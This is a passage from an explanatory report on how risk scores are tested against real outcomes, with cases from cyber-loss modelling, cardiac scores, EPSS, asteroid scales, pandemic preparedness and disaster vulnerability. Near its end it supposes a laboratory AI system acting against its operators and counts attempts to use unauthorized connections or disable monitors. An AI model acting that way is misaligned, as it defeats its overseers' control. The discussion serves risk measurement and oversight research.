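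A simulation turned the answers into a range of annual losses. It drew random values from one specialist's estimates at a time, so if someone was pessimistic about every step, the simulated losses reflected that. Mixing values from different people would have averaged out some of their disagreement and made the result look more certain than it was.

Doing this for all nine scenarios would have taken months, so for the other eight Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts. One human specialist checked its answers. On the ransomware scenario, which both the specialists and the model estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the specialists' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were often much lower, by up to 70%.

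#### How wide the results were

Those differences multiply. The human specialists expected AI to increase ransomware losses far more than the language model did, in some cases by more than ten times as much. A few very high values also pulled the specialists' average loss above at least three quarters of their simulated losses, so a budget based on that average would depend heavily on the highest estimates.

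The best AI of autumn 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The language model's generated explanation for the decreases was that clumsy AI tools might get in a skilled attacker's way. But Murray and colleagues found that part of the effect came from their method. The language model's ranges were often narrower and more even than those in the original estimates, and cutting off the highest values lowers the average loss even if nobody expects attacks to become less harmful.

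They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, and the gap between the human and language model estimates is reason enough to agree. Comparing the estimates still shows that the main uncertainty is in quantities rather than in the probabilities of individual steps, so a team with money for more research would learn most by counting attackers and measuring damage.

Specific numbers also exposed mistakes that a rating of "medium" or "high" might have hidden. One specialist, who had apparently overlooked the starting figure, gave a value for attacks with AI that was a third of the value without AI. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

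The estimates for "current" AI assume a system that solves about 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench, the best results in October 2025. The specialists also answered for more difficult tasks, so an analyst can update the model with a newer system's results without asking them again, until a system solves everything in the two sets.

#### What the model still lacks

The answers could be too low because the specialists were asked to assume only that the attacker had completed the previous step, not that every earlier step had succeeded. The method is still exact if an attacker can reach a step only by completing all the earlier ones. But if the specialists considered only the previous step, their estimates miss some of the dependence between steps. In the example of four safeguards with a shared weakness, using 70% for each one after the first gives a 10.3% chance that all four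 fail, when the correct figure is 16.4%. Murray and colleagues expect the test scores to account for part of this dependence, since a more capable AI helps at several steps.

There is also little data. Criminals rarely report their failures and victims often hide their losses, so nobody knows what share of attempts succeed. Neither set of tests includes tasks that involve deceiving people, although deception is central to phishing. Attackers also keep changing their methods, so figures from a few years ago may be out of date.

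The nine scenarios don't cover all cyber attacks. Murray and colleagues favoured kinds of attack that had been common in the past, which gave them more data but made them likely to miss new kinds. They also counted only economic harm. Adding up the nine losses would therefore leave out an unknown part of the total harm.

Scenario A fits this kind of model best, because criminals attacked hospitals and companies long before they had AI, and the record of those attacks provides a starting point. There is no such record for scenario B. Scenario C, in which institutions slowly come to depend on AI they can't check, is harder still, because it has no attempts to count and no obvious moment of success. A forecaster would first have to choose a measurable sign, such as a bank regulator being unable to reconstruct the reasons for most of the loan refusals it reviews in a year. People could then estimate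 the probability of that event, argue about the steps that lead to it, and check at the end of the year whether it had happened.

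## What happened when risk indices were tested against outcomes

There is no record of events yet against which to test a score for scenario C, in which institutions come to depend on AI they can't check. Researchers in medicine, computer security and disaster planning do have such records, so they can validate a score, which means comparing it with outcomes that its makers didn't use to build it. Some scores did very well, but one widely used index had the opposite of the expected relationship with three of four outcomes.

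### Points from patients' records

Doctors often estimate a patient's risk by adding up points for age, blood pressure, smoking and so on. The sum looks like the one in the invented example, but the points are based on what happened to earlier patients. The best-known scores come from the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948. Sullivan and co-authors explained the scoring method in a 2004 tutorial.

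*A method to construct a points system to predict cardiovascular disease* describes how to turn a regression into points. A statistician fits the regression to patients' records, which gives each factor a coefficient showing how much it changes the risk when the other factors stay the same. The statistician then divides each factor into categories, such as ages 50 to 59, and picks a typical value for each category. One category of each factor is the base and gets 0 points. For every other category, the statistician multiplies the coefficient by the difference between that category's typical value and the base's, divides by the amount that one point stands for, and rounds the result.

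*Patient-oriented risk score for predicting death 1 year after myocardial infarction* describes a score for people who have had a heart attack, in which one point stands for five years of ageing. The coefficient for age is 0.078 per year, so a point is worth 0.390. A 78-year-old belongs to an age group whose midpoint is 20 years above the base, and gets 4 points. Diabetes has a coefficient of 0.515, which is 1.32 points and rounds to 1. In the data, diabetes was as dangerous as 6.6 years of ageing, but after rounding it counts as five. The weights in any sum set how much of one factor is equivalent to a given amount of another, but here they were derived from patients' deaths.

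The last step turns the total score into a probability. *Predicting the occurrence of major adverse cardiac events within 30 days* gives a small example of a score for patients about to have surgery on their blood vessels. Diabetes adds 1 point, an operation on the arteries around the pelvis adds 1, and a high blood level of a hormone that signals heart strain adds 3.

| Points | Estimated risk of a major cardiac event within 30 days |
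|---|---|
| 0 | 2.49% |
| 1 | 5.01% |
| 2 | 9.83% |
| 3 | 18.40% |
| 4 | 31.80% |
| 5 | 49.10% |

These risks fit the formula

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + 0.7262 × points))

where 0.7262 is the coefficient for diabetes and a is about −3.67, the value that gives 2.49% at 0 points. Each extra point roughly doubles the odds. Dividing 3 points by the maximum of 5 would have given 60%, more than three times the estimate of 18.4%. The ratings for scenario B allowed four conversions to a percentage and gave no reason to prefer any of them, but here the patients' records determine the conversion.

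Framingham points cannot be read as a risk without the table that converts them. In an example from *Processed Food Consumption Based on the NOVA Classification*, a 55-year-old man with 17 points has a 29.4% risk of cardiovascular disease within ten years. According to the bands in *Association between Kidney Function and Framingham Global Cardiovascular Disease Risk Score*, a woman with 17 points has a risk between 6% and 20%.

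A table can also be wrong for a new group of patients. Suppose that at another hospital, the odds of a cardiac event after surgery are half as high at every point total. A patient with 3 points then has a risk of 10.1% instead of 18.4%. The score still ranks the patients correctly, so the hospital can keep the points and recalibrate the table by lowering a by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. If diabetes were more dangerous among its patients than in the original group, the hospital would have to refit the points as well. Either correction requires counting local outcomes. The examples with Framingham points come from studies of adults in Turkey and China, whose underlying risks may differ from those of adults in Massachusetts.

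### Which software flaws will attackers use?

Security teams have more flaws than they have time to fix, and two well-known scores help them choose which to fix first. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, using factors such as how easily an attacker can reach it and how much damage an attack could do. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit the flaw within the next 30 days. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) describes EPSS as a machine learning model that uses descriptions of flaws, the time since they were published and reports of attackers' activity. Its developers retrain it regularly and update its scores every day.

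FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains both systems, says in its CVSS guide that the score measures severity, not risk, and warns against using it alone to assess risk. Many organisations still use it to decide what to fix first, so it is reasonable to test how well it works for that purpose.

*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), which introduced the newer score, uses two measures to evaluate rules for choosing which flaws to fix. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that a team following the rule would have fixed, and efficiency is the share of fixed flaws that attackers exploited. A team that fixes everything has perfect coverage but wastes most of its effort. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) gives figures for three rules.

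| Rule | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Fix flaws with a CVSS score of at least 9.1 | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| Fix flaws above a cut-off on EPSS version 2 | 69.9% | 18.5% |
| Fix flaws above a cut-off on EPSS version 3 | 90.4% | 24.1% |

Attackers exploited about one in 16 of the flaws fixed under the CVSS rule, compared with about one in four under the best EPSS rule.

A second comparison holds coverage at 82%. To reach that with CVSS, a team has to fix every flaw that scores 7 or more, which is 58.1% of all published flaws. With EPSS version 3, it has to fix only 7.3%. A team that chose 58.1% of the flaws at random would expect to cover 58.1% of the exploited ones, so CVSS does 1.4 times as well as chance, while EPSS does about 11 times as well as chance.

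EPSS's developers produced these figures, and other researchers view EPSS less favourably. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) examined 600 flaws from Microsoft's monthly security updates, 13 of which were in a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. CVSS rated 12 of the 13 above 7, while EPSS gave most of them low probabilities. In a larger set, 275 exploited flaws (22.4%) had no EPSS score before the exploitation became known. The study concludes that EPSS may not be a reliable predictor.

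The missing scores are a serious limitation, because EPSS can't warn a team about a flaw that attackers find before anyone has catalogued it. The low probabilities are weaker evidence against EPSS. Suppose 10,000 flaws each have a 0.5% chance of exploitation and another 50 each have a 60% chance. Attackers will exploit about 50 of the first group and 30 of the second, so most exploited flaws will have had a very low probability even though every estimate was right. A fair test would check EPSS's calibration, and 13 cases are too few for that. The high CVSS ratings for the same 13 flaws are also weak evidence for CVSS, since more than half of all flaws score 7 or higher.

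The 30-day period also matters when a team reads an EPSS score. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) extended EPSS estimates to a full year to compare them more informatively with CVSS, "naively" (the paper's word) assuming that the score stays constant. On that assumption, an 8.8% chance of exploitation over 30 days becomes about 67% over twelve such periods. The true figure could be far lower if attackers lose interest in a flaw, or higher if someone publishes a tool for exploiting it.

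One objection to multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence was that attackers adapt to defences. This is less of a problem for EPSS than for a fixed formula, because its developers can retrain it on recent attacks. They can do so only because attackers exploit enough flaws to provide training data.

### An asteroid with a 3.1% chance of impact

Astronomers have no record of large asteroids hitting cities, but they can calculate an impact probability from measurements of the orbit and the laws of motion. They then use two scales to communicate it. The Torino scale has 11 levels, from 0 (no hazard) to 10 (global catastrophe), and the level depends on the probability of impact and the energy it would release. The Palermo scale, which is meant for specialists, compares the danger with the ordinary background risk:

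Palermo value = log₁₀(P / (f × T))

P is the impact probability and T is the number of years until the possible impact. The background rate f is the yearly chance that some object releasing at least as much energy hits the Earth. Astronomers estimate it as 0.03 × E^(−0.8), where E is the energy in megatons of TNT. A value of 0 means the asteroid is as dangerous as everything else of its size or larger over the same period, and −2 means it is a hundredth as dangerous.

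In late December 2024, astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4. According to NASA's review of lessons learned (2025), it reached Torino level 1 within three days, as some object does two or three times a year. By 28 January it had reached level 3, because it had at least a 1% chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. At that level, according to NPR (2025), "attention by the public and by public officials is merited" if the possible encounter is less than a decade away.

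The probability peaked three weeks later. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) gives the figures for 18 and 19 February, and The Watchers' *Impact probability for asteroid 2024 YR4 drops to 0.0017%* (2025) gives the last figure. The Palermo values below are calculated from the formula, assuming an energy of 8 megatons, a rough figure for an asteroid about 60 metres across.

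| Date in 2025 | Impact probability | Torino level | Palermo value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | About 1% | 3 | −0.7 |
| 18 February | 3.1% | 3 | −0.2 |
| 19 February | 1.5% | 3 | −0.5 |
| 25 February | 0.0017% | 0 | −3.4 |

Even at its peak, the asteroid was slightly less dangerous than the background over the same eight years.

The rise and sudden fall may look like a mistake by the astronomers, but it is how such estimates normally behave. Suppose the asteroid could pass anywhere along a line 100 times as wide as the Earth, with every position equally likely. The chance of a hit is then 1%. New observations shorten the line to 33 Earth widths, and if the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%. Further observations shorten the line again, this time to a part that doesn't include the Earth, and the chance drops to almost nothing. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant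 impact risk* describes the same process, in which a growing share of the remaining orbits led to an impact until new observations ruled nearly all of those out. (ESA's own peak estimate was 2.8%.)

Probabilities also limit how often an estimate should rise this much. If astronomers' estimates are sound, at most about a third of the asteroids that start at 1% should ever reach 3.1%. If more did, the first estimates would have been too low on average. Researchers could check this over many asteroids. No such limit applies to a composite score or to the AI Safety Clock, which could move toward midnight year after year without showing that its earlier settings were wrong.

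Live Science's *'Just the tip of the iceberg'* points out that the Torino level stayed at 3 while the chance rose above 3% and fell back to 1.5%. Bands often hide changes like this threefold one, but it did little harm here because NASA also published the probability. Both scales cover only impacts on the Earth. On 25 February the asteroid's Torino level was 0, although it still had a 1.7% chance of hitting the Moon, a thousand times its chance of hitting the Earth.

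### Ranking countries before a pandemic

The Global Health Security Index (GHS Index) is much more like the scores for AI. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published it in October 2019, weeks before COVID-19 appeared. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. A panel of experts helped design the framework, which used 140 questions in six categories. The United States came first with 83.5, followed by the United Kingdom with 77.9. The average was about 40.

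The index predicted COVID-19 outcomes poorly in the first comparisons. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, ranked 36 wealthy countries on cases, deaths, tests and recoveries up to 15 May 2020. The correlation between this ranking and the index was −0.41, so countries with better preparedness scores tended to do worse. The United States came 32nd and the United Kingdom 35th. New Zealand, which shared 35th place in the index, came first.

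The performance measure is itself a composite score with equal weights, and one of its parts, the recovery rate, is badly flawed. New Zealand's rate is 124%, which is impossible, and the United Kingdom's is 0.45%, almost certainly because it hardly recorded any recoveries. But dropping recoveries from the published table leaves the same five countries at the bottom, including the top three in the index: the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. The flaw therefore doesn't explain why those three did so badly.

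Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, looked at more countries and allowed for other factors. The index did not significantly predict deaths per million up to 1 July 2020, but age did. Each extra percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with about 10% more deaths per million. Air travel from affected Chinese cities explained most of the variation in how quickly countries found their first case, and the index explained little of it.

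These studies used reported deaths, which depend on how well a country counts. In an invented example, a well-prepared country has 100 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people and records 90% of them, while a less prepared country has 150 and records 40%. The reported rates are then 90 and 60, so the better-prepared country appears to have done worse, partly because being prepared made it better at counting deaths. Its people may also be older, and COVID-19 killed older people far more often.

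Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, corrected for both problems. They adjusted for the age of each population and used excess deaths, which are deaths beyond the number expected in normal times and include those that nobody attributed to COVID-19. After these corrections, better-prepared countries had lower mortality. According to the GHS Index's own website, this was true of the "vast majority" of countries with strong capacities.

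*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* shows how the result changes with each correction. The table gives the ratio of death rates associated with each 10% increase in the index, 300 days after a country's first case, holding income constant. A ratio below 1 means fewer deaths.

| Measure of deaths | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
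| Reported deaths | 1.03 | 0.93 to 1.14 |
| Corrected for unrecorded deaths | 0.93 | 0.83 to 1.04 |
| Corrected for unrecorded deaths and age | 0.90 | 0.81 to 1.00 |

The evidence for a 10% reduction is modest because the last interval extends to 1, which would mean no reduction. The evidence for a reduction is stronger at 100 days, when the ratio was 0.84 (interval 0.75 to 0.95).

The result of such a test can also depend on when it is done. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger EU countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between the index and deaths per person was 0.52. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths per person, as the index's makers would have expected. The result can also depend on which countries are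 included. PHCC, a New Zealand public health centre, reports that higher scores strongly predicted lower excess mortality in non-island countries but had no meaningful relation to it in island countries.

The early studies show that nobody could have used the index to predict which countries would report the most deaths in the first months, although many readers took the preparedness ranking as such a prediction. The later studies are better evidence about whether preparedness helps, because they make standard corrections for unrecorded deaths and age, which distort the comparison in known ways. However, the researchers chose these corrections after the first results were known, and some of Ledesma's co-authors work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the index. Neither weakness makes the result wrong, but a study by independent researchers who fixed their method before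 the next pandemic would be more convincing.

Even the favourable results don't make a score of 83.5 a probability. A doctor can look up 17 points in a table, but no table gives the expected deaths for a country that scores 83.5, and the experience of the United States suggests that the ranges in one would be very wide. Think Global Health argues that indices like this one are meant only to find gaps in a country's capacities and attract money to fill them, not to predict outcomes. That purpose is reasonable, but a list of gaps would serve it without a total or ranking.

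### Hurricane Sandy and the vulnerable neighbourhoods

Social vulnerability indices are meant to identify the places where people will have most trouble coping with a disaster, using census figures on factors such as poverty, age and housing. US agencies use them to plan for emergencies and distribute money. *How Valid Are Social Vulnerability Models?* (Rufat, Tate and colleagues, 2019) compared four models with what happened when Hurricane Sandy struck New York and New Jersey in 2012.

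Two of the indices share the name Social Vulnerability Index. SoVI, from the University of South Carolina, uses a statistical method to condense 27 variables into a few factors, then adds up the factors. SVI, from the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), adds 15 variables with equal weights. A third index uses weights from experts. The researchers looked at four outcomes in each census tract and controlled for flood depth. In the table, a plus sign means that tracts with higher vulnerability scores had significantly worse outcomes, and a minus sign means significantly better outcomes.

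| Index | People applying for aid | Renters with losses | Damaged homes | Property loss relative to home values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoVI | + | None | + | None |
| Expert weights | + | + | + | None |
| CDC's SVI | None | − | − | − |

The three indices correlated with one another at 0.35 to 0.75 but hardly at all with the outcomes. Someone who had checked a new index only against an established one would have concluded that the new one worked.

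The plus signs also don't necessarily show a strong relation, because with up to 1,084 tracts even a weak one can be statistically significant. In the simplest version of the analysis, an index and the flood depth together explained at most 14% of the differences between tracts. That 14% was for the CDC index, in a case where the relation ran opposite to the expected direction. The highest figure for the other two indices was 6%.

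The fourth model did best. It sorts tracts into five types of neighbourhood instead of giving them a score, and all four outcomes differed between the types. But the type with many elderly people and nursing homes had the most consistently bad outcomes. The type the researchers labelled simply "high vulnerability" did significantly worse only on property loss. The approach builds on Rufat's own earlier work, so a test by other researchers would be stronger evidence.

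Manhattan partly explains the poor results, because many people there rent and have no car. The indices count both as signs of vulnerability, but in an expensive district with good public transport they often aren't. Experts can choose a factor that indicates higher vulnerability in most places but lower vulnerability in the place that floods.

The CDC team replied in *On the Validity of Validation* (Flanagan, Hallisey and colleagues, 2019). Their best objection is that the outcomes all come from a federal aid programme. Poor people may not apply, or may give up halfway, so the most vulnerable tracts could look less damaged than they were. The team also pointed out that expensive homes tend to be near the ocean, where the storm hit first, and that one hurricane can't show whether an index works for epidemics or wildfires. They rejected the explanation about Manhattan, arguing that the attacks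 of September 2001 showed how vulnerable people in crowded high-rise districts can be.

Flanagan and colleagues accepted that their index had not identified the most vulnerable people in this study, but argued that no single outcome represents social vulnerability, so researchers have to validate an index separately for each use. This is fair, but it also means that an agency shouldn't treat the index's general reputation as evidence that it works for flood aid. Rufat and colleagues advised caution in high-stakes decisions until researchers understand these indices better.

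Researchers could find another problem with SoVI without waiting for a disaster. Its factors depend on correlations among all the places in the analysis, so the same place, with the same data, can get a very different score when the analyst includes a different set of other places. An increase in unemployment can even lower a place's measured vulnerability. Anyone who builds a risk score for AI can run a similar check by making one factor worse and seeing whether the score rises.

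### When people respond to the score

People change what they do when a score affects their money or reputation. The World Bank's *Doing Business* report, an index of business rules rather than of risk, is a well-documented case. Governments cared a great deal about their position in it. In 2021 the law firm WilmerHale, which the bank had hired to investigate, reported that staff had altered China's data in the 2018 edition, keeping the country in 78th place when it would otherwise have dropped to 85th. The bank then stopped publishing *Doing Business*.

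A score can misdirect effort even when nobody falsifies anything. Suppose a manager judges a security team by how many flaws with a CVSS score of 7 or more it leaves unfixed. The team has to work through 58% of all published flaws, most of which attackers will never use, and has no reason to look at the rest, which include about 18% of the exploited flaws. The team could have an excellent record by this measure while attackers used a flaw that scored 6.

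Scores for AI agents offer similar opportunities. Under *Recursive Governance*, 14 read-only tools were enough to move one agent from Tier 3 to Tier 2. If a developer combined them into one tool that reads all the same data, the agent's score would fall from 15.4 to 12.8, returning it to Tier 3. The developer might do this for good engineering reasons, without thinking about the tier.

EPSS is harder to exploit in this way than a score that nobody compares with outcomes, because its developers keep comparing it with real attacks. If attackers began to avoid flaws with high scores, the developers would see the change in new data and could retrain the model.

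### What could test a score for AI?

Recorded incidents, the obvious choice, have the same weakness as reported COVID-19 deaths. A company that monitors its systems closely will find and report more failures than one that doesn't, so a simple comparison could make careful companies appear more dangerous. Researchers would need to estimate what each company misses, for example by auditing a random sample of each system's activity for failures.

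The incidents also have to be new. *CORTEX* bases its likelihood ratings on the AI Incident Database, so comparing its scores with incidents already in that database would partly test them against the data used to produce them. The scores could instead be published now and checked against incidents from the following two years. *Recursive Governance* has tried its formula on 17 simulated agents, which helps find mistakes in the formula but can't show whether Tier 1 agents cause more harm than Tier 3 agents.

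A good risk score may also seem to predict poorly because people acted on it. NVIDIA gives products in its higher risk categories extra scrutiny. If that scrutiny works, those products could have no more incidents than the others, and a researcher might conclude that the categories were meaningless. To avoid this mistake, the researcher would have to compare products with similar ratings that got different amounts of scrutiny, such as those just above and just below a cut-off.

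Any test of a risk score should also test a simple measure for comparison. Imagine 1,000 AI agents, 50 of which cause an incident during the following year. A team reviews the 100 agents with the highest scores and finds that they include 20 of the 50. Coverage is 40%, four times what a random choice would achieve. But if the 100 agents with the most users also include 20 of the 50, the score did no better than a count of users. In the first months of the pandemic, the GHS Index did worse than a similarly simple measure, the share of elderly people.

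Such a test is possible for scenario A, in which criminals misuse a cyber agent, because attacks are common and victims report at least some of them. Scenario B, in which a laboratory system acts against its operators, is much harder to test. If ten laboratories each ran such systems for five years without an incident, that would be reassuring but not conclusive. Even if each laboratory had a 6% chance of an incident every year, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in those 50 laboratory-years.

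Near misses would provide more data. A laboratory could count how often its systems try to use an unauthorized connection or disable a monitor, including attempts that safeguards stop. Researchers could then check whether systems rated higher for autonomy make more of these attempts. If they do, that would validate the rating as a guide to attempts, but researchers would still have to find out how often an attempt leads to harm. Attempts might also differ in importance, since one by a system that understood what it was doing could matter more than a hundred harmless ones by a confused system.

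For scenario C, the only practical test may be intermediate events, such as unexplained loan refusals. Researchers could compare a score that ranked banks by their dependence on AI with regulators' findings within a year or two. They would have to choose the events before seeing the results, because afterward they could match almost any score with something that went wrong.
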